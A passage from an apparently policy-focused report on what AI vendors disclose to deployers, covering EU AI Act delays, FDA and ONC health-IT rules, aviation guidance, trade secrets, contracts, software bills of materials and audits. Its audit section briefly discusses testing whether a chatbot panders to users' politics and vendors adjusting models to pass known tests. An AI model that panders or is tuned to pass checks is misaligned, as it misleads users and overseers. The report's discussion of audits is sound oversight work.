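Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley attributes the first delay mainly to technical standards not being ready. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

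A vendor that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply, so the standards could settle in practice what a deployer must be able to "interpret" and what a log must contain. According to Orrick, the Commission must now also request unified standards, so that a medical device maker, for example, can follow one set for both the AI Act and the older product rules.

Orrick explains that a stand-alone system sold before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if the vendor substantially modifies it after that date. Cooley adds that the vendor can keep selling new units of the same model if the design stays materially the same. A fault detector launched in November 2027 and left unchanged might never have to meet Article 13. A vendor that retrains its model every few months will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and has an incentive to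 decide that it is not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

In US medicine, the quality of an explanation can determine whether a product needs FDA oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion.

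Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises four conditions the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signal patterns. It must work from information that clinicians already use, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must suggest options and not issue commands. A clinician must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

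To satisfy the last condition, FDA recommends that vendors state who should use the software and for what, and describe the input data it needs and the quality required. They should explain its methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. With each output, they should give the clinician the patient-specific information needed to check it.

FDA makes no exception for proprietary methods. A vendor can keep its code and model weights private, but it still has to describe to clinicians how the software reaches a recommendation and on what evidence. If it withholds that description, the software counts as a device and FDA regulates it as one.

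Software used in urgent situations is less likely to meet the condition. A doctor choosing an antibiotic from a list may have time to read why the software prefers one, but a nurse responding to an alarm does not, and FDA is concerned that people short of time rely more heavily on the software. The exclusion therefore tends to be unavailable where operators would find an explanation hardest to use. The experiments with clinicians suggest that FDA is right to regulate the software in those situations, but its involvement does not guarantee that operators learn more, because the public summaries of devices it has cleared often omit basic facts.

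A sepsis score would have difficulty meeting at least two of the conditions. Mondaq reports that FDA treats a single test result as ordinary medical information but continuous or repeated measurements as a pattern. Epic's score uses repeated measurements and is meant to prompt quick action. The 2022 version of the guidance listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. However, the guidance is not binding, and a vendor can argue that its product is different.

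The condition also depends on what a vendor could reasonably expect a clinician to review, not on whether clinicians catch errors. A vendor can meet it with a well-written description, without running an experiment.

### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Another US rule, HTI-1, required disclosure directly. The health-IT office ONC finalised it in December 2023. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines the tools the rule covers as those that derive relationships from training or example data and use them to support decisions. From January 2025, certified health-record software that came with such a tool had to give users access to 31 source attributes, also known as a model card.

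Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what users could learn about a tool from the disclosures: who had built and funded it, which patients it was for, its known risks, what data it had learned from, how well it had performed in validation, and how the vendor would maintain and monitor it. The vendor could mark some items as unavailable, including results from outside hospitals. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for one of Medicare's payment programmes, and 99% of hospitals reported having it in 2024.

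ONC abolished the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the source attributes, users' access to them, and vendors' separate duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

ONC had given its reasons for the repeal when it proposed it in the Federal Register (2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. In 2023 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it could find no sign of them. Developers also complained that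 the rule applied to makers of certified software but not to the many other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC also cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

The final rule gave much the same reasons. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC also regarded the safety of algorithms as a matter for FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that developers freed from unnecessary requirements will have more time for what their customers need.

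Many of those customers disagreed. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the American Hospital Association asked it to leave the decision-support requirements unchanged. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) that hospitals and clinicians objected to taking over the work of vetting AI. Some commenters said that ONC had been looking for the wrong readers, since the committee deciding whether to buy a tool was more likely to open its model card than a nurse on a night shift.

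California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the repeal, citing an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in 2022. According to the letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models and said that important information was behind "proprietary walls". Federal law nevertheless requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use a patient's race, sex, age or disability. Bonta argued that ONC should improve model cards if they were hard to use.

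Neither document reports how many people opened the cards. Health-record software commonly logs what its users view, so the developers could probably have supplied a count. California cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems, and people who rate information as important may not use it.

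ONC is probably right about bedside use. Its case is weaker on purchasing, because a committee can read a card once without leaving a public record. Nobody has shown that the cards improved care, but they had been available for less than a year when ONC proposed abolishing them, which gave hospitals little time to evaluate a model, replace it and publish the results.

After 28 December, what a hospital learns will depend much more on its contract. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters warned developers could charge extra for features the rule no longer requires. ONC replied that customers might then be able to see what each feature costs. It expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. Holland & Knight notes that ONC may revisit AI oversight in a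 later rule, HTI-6.

Regulators can sometimes find out for themselves how a tool performs after installation, which a model card cannot show. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved 22 of every 38 that it had not, bringing the total to 84%. These figures are public because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them.

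### Aviation's objectives for crews and investigators

The AI Act leaves aviation largely to its own regulators. When the Commission writes aviation rules that concern AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but those requirements don't bind aircraft makers directly. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken on the detailed work.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Unlike the AI Act, it separates the explanation a pilot or controller needs during a flight from the one an engineer, certifier or accident investigator needs afterwards.

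The developer should decide which outputs need explaining to operators, whom EASA calls end users. Each explanation should be clear and unambiguous, and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, its timing should suit the urgency of the situation, and the user should be able to ask for more detail. The developer should also make sure that the explanation is valid, which amounts to a faithfulness requirement that the AI Act lacks. The developer could meet this requirement for a simple model with tests like those on the generator formula, but there is no reliable way yet to meet it for a large language model's written reasons.

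The system should also indicate its confidence level and monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits the developer designed it for. Users need training in what to do when the system reports a value outside those limits. Such a monitor can miss a false but plausible reading, which may be detectable only by comparing it with a reading from a second sensor, a check Boeing added to MCAS.

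EASA wants the system to record the data investigators would need to explain its behaviour and its interactions with the crew, and wants a means of retrieving that data. This is more specific than the AI Act's logging duty, since the purpose of the record determines what goes into it. A developer following the guidance would have to work out in advance what an investigator would need to know. The developer would also find it hard to justify a design that sent the best evidence of a crash to the manufacturer's servers and marked the vehicle's copy for deletion.

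These objectives will not bind developers until EASA adopts a final text and the rules for each field refer to it. For now, EASA uses the guidance in early projects with companies that want to certify AI. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, with detailed specifications and ways of complying with them, and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply these to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

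### How far trade secrets protect a vendor

Vendors that refuse to disclose something often call it a trade secret. Under a 2016 EU directive, information qualifies if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights usually meet that definition, and a list of its inputs may too. The directive does not override laws that require a company to give information to the public or to the authorities.

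The EU's Court of Justice considered how to weigh trade secrets against a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, how it had reached that result. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

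The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. In the generator example, a comparable answer would be that if the flag had been off, the score would have been 0.4 and the alarm would not have sounded.

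The Court ruled out both automatic refusal and automatic disclosure of trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides what the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state could not decide the outcome in advance.

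The ruling interprets a right held by individuals whose personal data went into an automated decision with serious consequences for them, so it gives operators no rights of their own. Vibration readings from a generator are not personal data, and an engineer asking about an alarm is not the subject of a decision. A patient's sepsis score uses personal data, but if a nurse decides what to do about it, the decision may not be automated in the GDPR's sense. It could be if staff follow the score so closely that it effectively determines what they do. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others draw strongly on it.

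A regulator or arbitrator could still apply the Court's approach to secrecy elsewhere, examining a disputed input in private and telling the power company only what it needs to interpret the alarm. The ruling also weakens the claim that a vendor must choose between revealing its algorithm and revealing nothing, because an explanation of one result can omit nearly all of the model. Neither point obliges a court to order disclosure outside data-protection law, so a power company would need another legal basis, such as Article 13 of the AI Act or a clause in its contract.

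Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled the user of a connected machine to the data the machine generates. The manufacturer can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy only in exceptional cases. A power company could use this right to obtain its own generator's readings, which are some of the inputs to the vendor's software. The right doesn't extend to conclusions the software has inferred from those readings, or to data from other customers' machines, so it would not cover the hidden flag.

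Under trade-secret law in both the EU and the US, a company that lawfully owns a product may generally test it or take it apart to learn how it works. This would protect someone like Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist who reproduced the Therac-25's fault on the hospital's own machine. It helps the customer of a hosted model much less, because that customer never possesses the model. A vendor's licence can also forbid such testing, even when the software runs on the customer's own computers.

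## Contracts, technical access and outside inspection

A deployer with no legal right to information can still make its disclosure a condition of buying the product. It should do so before signing, because a power company has little to bargain with once its maintenance schedule depends on a vendor's alerts. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) makes a similar argument about American infrastructure as a whole. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, where problems become too expensive to fix once companies depend on it.

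### Terms to ask for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives industrial buyers a list of things to demand. Seven other agencies, from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, helped to write it. It is voluntary, so vendors can refuse. It advises companies to seek:

- explicit details, in the contract, of the product's AI features
- a list of the software components, with the origin of any AI models and where they run
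- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the company's data, including for training
- the option of running the product on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor
- the power to switch AI features off and on under agreed conditions

The vendor must give notice once there is an "indication" of trouble, even if no defect has been proven. AECL told a hospital in Yakima that nobody else had had an accident with a Therac-25. Under a clause like this, the earlier injury in Hamilton would arguably have required a warning. The clause still relies on the vendor's judgement, so a buyer could specify some events that require notice, such as a missed fault that damaged another customer's machine.

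Running the product on site lets the deployer decide when to install updates and keeps the product working if the internet connection fails. It does not make the model easier to understand, and it can cut off useful information. For example, the invented generator tool's hidden flag reports failures at other plants, and a fully disconnected copy would lose those reports.

The guidance gives control of the off switch to "the operator", a word it generally uses for the company. The contract and the site's procedures should therefore specify who in the control room may use the switch and what takes over afterwards. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend falling back on conventional automation or manual control, but warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots switched off the motor that MCAS was using and then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. A plant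 should practise the fallback at full load before it counts the switch as a safeguard.

The list of demands omits two important items, error rates and notice before updates. Elsewhere the guidance tells companies to learn how a system's false alarms compare with its real ones, but it does not tell them to get the figures from the vendor. In its fictional generator project, the buyer requires that false alarms be "rare", which would be hard to enforce. A limit such as "no more than two false alarms per machine per year, as confirmed by inspection" would be much easier to enforce.

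### Component lists

A software bill of materials lists the parts that make up a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for an AI system. They include the system's models and datasets, the hardware and software it runs on, its security measures, and the date of its last update.

The most useful entry for the generator tool would be the one on data flow, which covers how data moves between components and which external services the system uses. An accurate entry would show a feed from outside the plant, so the engineer would know that temperature and vibration are not the only inputs. It would not show how much the feed affects the score or whether the flag is on today.

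The entry for each model should give its version, known weaknesses and any earlier model it came from. It should also include a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file changes. Without seeing the model's weights, a deployer can compare two hashes to tell whether the vendor has replaced the model. A vendor that builds on another company's hosted model does not have the file, so it would have to enter the hash as unknown.

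The G7 agencies wrote their list for cybersecurity. Its performance measures cover resistance to attack, uptime and response speed, but not how often the system is wrong. A vendor could therefore complete every entry without telling a hospital how many sepsis cases its score misses. The agencies also considered an entry on how much the system decides by itself, but left it out.

In July 2026 CISA and partner agencies updated their advice on component lists for software in general. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends that whoever writes the list state whether each missing item is unknown to them or withheld. A buyer who learns that the vendor is withholding the source of a data feed can negotiate for it, but if the vendor does not know the source, the buyer has to ask the vendor's supplier or do without.

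The agencies also recommend a new list with every version. They acknowledge that hosted software changes so often that this could overwhelm both sides, and suggest automatic snapshots as one solution.

According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), US law requires these lists for medical devices that count as "cyber devices", and FDA may refuse an application if the list is inadequate. The US Commerce Department planned to require car makers and importers to file lists for connected vehicles, but dropped the plan after comments about the sensitivity of the information. Those companies must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains, and produce their records on request. For other products, Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers consider a contract term requiring an updated list whenever models, datasets or components change.

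NIST is planning guidance that may eventually help buyers write such terms. An April 2026 concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes a profile for critical infrastructure that would help companies tell suppliers what they need. Its examples include plant monitors that watch for conditions outside the system's verified range, and diagnostic assistants that use component lists to give traceable reasons. The note contains no requirements that a buyer could copy into a contract. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page listed only the concept note in mid-2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft since.

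### What each technical arrangement reveals

**Fixed versions.** The vendor can agree to keep a named version running until a set date and to announce its replacement in advance. The deployer can then run both versions on the same readings for a few weeks, with only the old one raising alarms, and have engineers examine each disagreement. Running both versions on stored cases makes the comparison quicker. If an update changes the result in one case out of 200, 500 randomly chosen cases have a 92% chance of including at least one changed result (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), while 100 cases have only a 39% chance.

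The comparison shows that the product behaves differently, but not why. The contract also has to define "version" broadly, because a vendor could change the instructions, alarm limits or data sources without changing the model. A version that can't be changed keeps its faults, so the vendor needs permission to make urgent repairs, with notice on the same day.

**Exportable logs.** CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the time, inputs and outputs of a predictive maintenance system, and identifying the AI in the logs separately from people and other machines. The deployer should keep its own copy of the logs in a format that other software can read.

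A plant can create part of this record without the vendor's help. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out and that the vendor's software have no standing access to its network. The plant can save a copy of everything it sends as it leaves. That copy would not include the vendor's own inputs, but the vendor could log their values under neutral labels such as "external input 1". An engineer would then see that alarms tend to follow external input 1, even if the vendor never said what it was.

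With a separate **test copy**, engineers can try made-up readings without affecting the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise testing first on dedicated equipment and then on a realistic setup that includes actual hardware, before using the product in production. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match its behavior in practice. For a test copy, this holds only if its version, settings and data feeds match those of the live product. The vendor should also let engineers set every input, including any the vendor does not name, such as the generator tool's flag.

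**Confidence and out-of-range signals.** A confidence score is useful once the deployer has checked it against what later happened. An out-of-range signal warns that today's readings are unlike those used to train or test the model. It has to consider the readings together as well as one at a time. Suppose temperature and vibration normally rise and fall together, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.9. Today temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above its average (z₁ = 1.5) and vibration is 1.5 below (z₂ = −1.5). Neither is remarkable alone. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

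(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

If healthy readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, a value this high would occur by chance about once in six billion readings. Real sensors produce extreme values more often than that, so engineers would set the warning limit from the plant's own history. The vendor needs to supply only five numbers for the calculation (two averages, two standard deviations and a correlation), and can do so without revealing how the model calculates its score. A high value could mean that the machine is behaving unusually or that a sensor is broken, and either gives the operator a reason to distrust the model's output.

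**Records held by a third party.** Software buyers sometimes have an independent company hold a copy of the program, for release if the vendor goes bankrupt. A similar arrangement could preserve each version's model, settings and test results, for release to investigators after an accident. The deployer would learn nothing from the deposit during normal operation, but the version that failed would survive later updates. The deposit would have to include the surrounding software and the values of any outside feeds, because investigators could not reproduce an alarm from the weights alone. A vendor that builds on another company's hosted model cannot deposit that model, only its own prompts, documents and records of the answers it received.

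### Inspection by a trusted outsider

A vendor that will not show something to its customers may still show it to an auditor who promises to keep it confidential. What the auditor can discover depends on the access they are given, as Casper and colleagues explain in detail.

An auditor who can only query a model can run test cases and search for inputs that make it fail. This can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. A vendor that knows the test cases can also adjust the model to pass them. If the product filters out bad answers, the auditor cannot test the model without the filter, so a safe result may depend on a filter that the vendor later changes.

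White-box access makes the search for failures far more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a mistake. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a chatbot panders to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect cases in which it did not pander. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's internal values, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander, although such methods are still imperfect.

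Outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace a fault in the AI system to the data or design decision that caused it, and spend time on tests the vendor has not done. For a generator's fault detector, records of the training data and of the faults it missed may well be more useful to the auditor than the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access, recommending it as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and a vendor that offers an auditor only documents meets neither standard.

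Casper and colleagues also describe ways to protect the vendor. An auditor can develop analyses on a mock version of the model, then send them to run on the vendor's servers, so the weights never leave. Some results could still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the vendor needs a way to object to a request and someone to rule on the objection. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work at the vendor's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditing already uses confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules to protect the companies being audited.

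Under such an arrangement, the power company could ask a narrow question, such as whether anything other than its own readings can push the fault score over the alarm limit. The auditor could answer "yes, one outside input, which adds at most 0.4" without saying where the input comes from. Knowing that maximum, an operator could work out which alarms depend on the hidden input.

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the most advanced general-purpose models had only black-box access, usually the same as any customer's. A few government institutes had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. Most assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended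 on their goodwill.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the time no one had got beyond the first. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Their proposal is for general-purpose models, so it would cover the language model behind a maintenance assistant but not a conventional fault detector. A power company would have to arrange its own audit of the detector, perhaps with the vendor's other customers. If the customers shared the cost, the vendor would not be choosing and paying its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

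A deployer that receives an audit report should check which version the auditor examined, what access the auditor had, and what would make the findings out of date. For example, a report on the March version that relied only on queries is weak evidence about the version running in November.

### Vendors' objections

**Trade secrets.** A vendor may argue that its information is valuable because competitors lack it, that competitors will learn whatever its customers learn, and that it cannot separate the valuable parts from the rest. The first claim is true of a model's weights and perhaps its list of inputs, but hardly of a version number or a sensor's status. Whether competitors learn what customers learn depends on who receives the information and on what terms. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one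 another. A vendor can usually separate out the valuable parts, for example by logging an input under a neutral label or sharing an auditor's yes-or-no answer instead of the details.

Companies have also argued that nobody needs deeper access. While lobbying the EU on the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is more plausible for measuring how often a system makes errors, which doesn't require source code, than for finding out why it makes them.

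The security argument against disclosure correctly holds that detailed knowledge of a system helps attackers and that every additional copy can leak. Attackers can apply to stolen weights the same techniques that auditors use with white-box access, so weights should stay on the vendor's servers or in a secure room. But this is not a reason to tell customers less about everything else. When somebody discovers a flaw in a common software component, a utility with a component list can check at once whether its product contains that component, instead of waiting for the vendor to tell it while attackers may already be looking for vulnerable systems.

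Documents and tests take vendors' staff time, frequent updates make this a recurring expense, and customers end up paying for it, but the expense varies greatly. Software can attach a version number to every alert for almost nothing, and vendors need test results for their own work. Independent audits and frozen versions cost much more, so buyers should save those demands for products that can cause serious harm. If vendors provide no information, each customer has to investigate the same product separately. If 50 plants each spend 40 hours working out a tool's false-alarm rate, they use 2,000 hours on a figure that the vendor could have calculated once from the plants' pooled results.

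The US source attributes were ended over the objection that nobody can use such information. Its premise, that clinicians have little time or training for technical documents, fits several experiments in which extra detail did not help people or made their decisions worse. But the conclusion follows only if operators are the only readers. Engineers, auditors and accident investigators have more time, so vendors should keep the operator's screen short and put the rest in a file for them.

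### When several suppliers share the work

Suppose a power company buys a maintenance assistant from a turbine maker. A sensor company supplies the anomaly scores, another firm's software searches the manuals, and a language model on another company's servers writes the recommendations. If the assistant recommends inspecting the wrong pump, the sensor company knows how it calculated the score, the search firm knows which pages its software returned, the model's developer knows which version answered, and the turbine maker knows what instructions it gave. Each may truthfully report that its own part worked as designed.

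*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains why failures are hard to trace when one AI model's output becomes another's input. Different causes can produce the same output. For example, an anomaly score of 0.7 might come from a worn bearing or a failing sensor. If an AI assistant receives only the score, nobody can tell the cause from its recommendation. Responsibility is also spread across companies, which makes it easier for each to blame another.

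Notices of changes to the model can also get lost or delayed. A notice might go from the model's developer to a cloud company, then to the turbine maker and then to the plant. If each of the three companies passes on 90% of such notices, about 73% reach the plant (0.9³). If each takes five working days, the notices arrive three weeks late.

Contracts can reduce these problems by making the turbine maker responsible for assembling a single account and requiring each supplier to pass on notices within a day. Every request should carry an identifier that all the suppliers record, so an investigator can match their logs. The deployer can rerun stored cases through the whole chain. This detects any supplier's change that affects those cases, but does not show which supplier made it.

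Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can influence their suppliers. A small water company usually cannot, and may have to negotiate jointly with others. It should be careful about using a second vendor's product to check the first, because both may depend on the same underlying model and make the same mistake.

### A simpler model, or none

Some of these problems disappear if the deployer chooses a model that people can understand. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She also argued that, for data in well-defined columns, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. For example,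 a short set of rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

Rudin proposed that any organisation introducing an opaque model should also report how well an interpretable one performs. A power company can ask for this when it invites bids. If the opaque model catches 47 of 50 past faults and the interpretable one catches 45, the difference could be due to chance, and the interpretable model is probably the better choice. This approach works well for temperatures and vibration levels, but scans and free text are harder, and an interpretable model may lose too much accuracy on them.

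An interpretable model mainly helps the deployer's engineers, who have time to look for its weak points. It does not solve every problem, as the generator formula and the apartment-pricing experiments showed.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial systems. A deployer should compare any product with what its staff achieve now, since going without AI can also be dangerous if people are missing faults that it would catch. But if the vendor will not provide error rates and the deployer has too few cases to measure them, the deployer cannot make that comparison. If the product's mistakes could kill someone, that is a good reason not to buy it, or to use it only where a person or a separate instrument would catch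 its errors.

### The least information that will do

The table gives a minimum for each of the operator's five questions. "Evidence" means that experiments, validation studies or accident records support the entry. "Judgement" means that the entry is a reasonable inference that nobody has tested directly.

| Operator's question | Least information needed | Who must hold it | How fast it must arrive | Basis |
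|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing now? | Whether it is on, which inputs are live, and what it will do next | The operator, on screen | Within seconds, and without asking | Evidence, mostly from simulations with students and other volunteers |
| Why did it produce this output? | The main inputs behind it, including any from outside the site, in terms the operator can check | The operator; the deployer's engineers need the full list of inputs | With the output | Judgement. Theory shows that leaving out an input can mislead, but experiments have found mixed effects from giving reasons |
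| Can I rely on it in this case? | False alarms and missed cases at the alarm limit in use, and a warning when readings are unusual | The deployer, which gives the operator a short version | Error record before first use; warning with the output | Evidence for the error record, from hospital studies; mostly judgement for the warning, which one experiment with lay people supports |
| What has changed? | The version, the date, what the vendor altered, and results on stored cases | The deployer, which tells operators what will look different | Before the update, or the same day for an urgent repair | Evidence that unannounced changes happen and that tests can detect many of them; judgement on the timing |
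| What happened in the incident? | Inputs, output, version, settings and the operator's actions, recorded at the time | The deployer, in storage the vendor cannot alter; investigators on request | Recorded at once; handed over within days | Evidence from accidents that records get lost or withheld; judgement on the exact contents and deadline |
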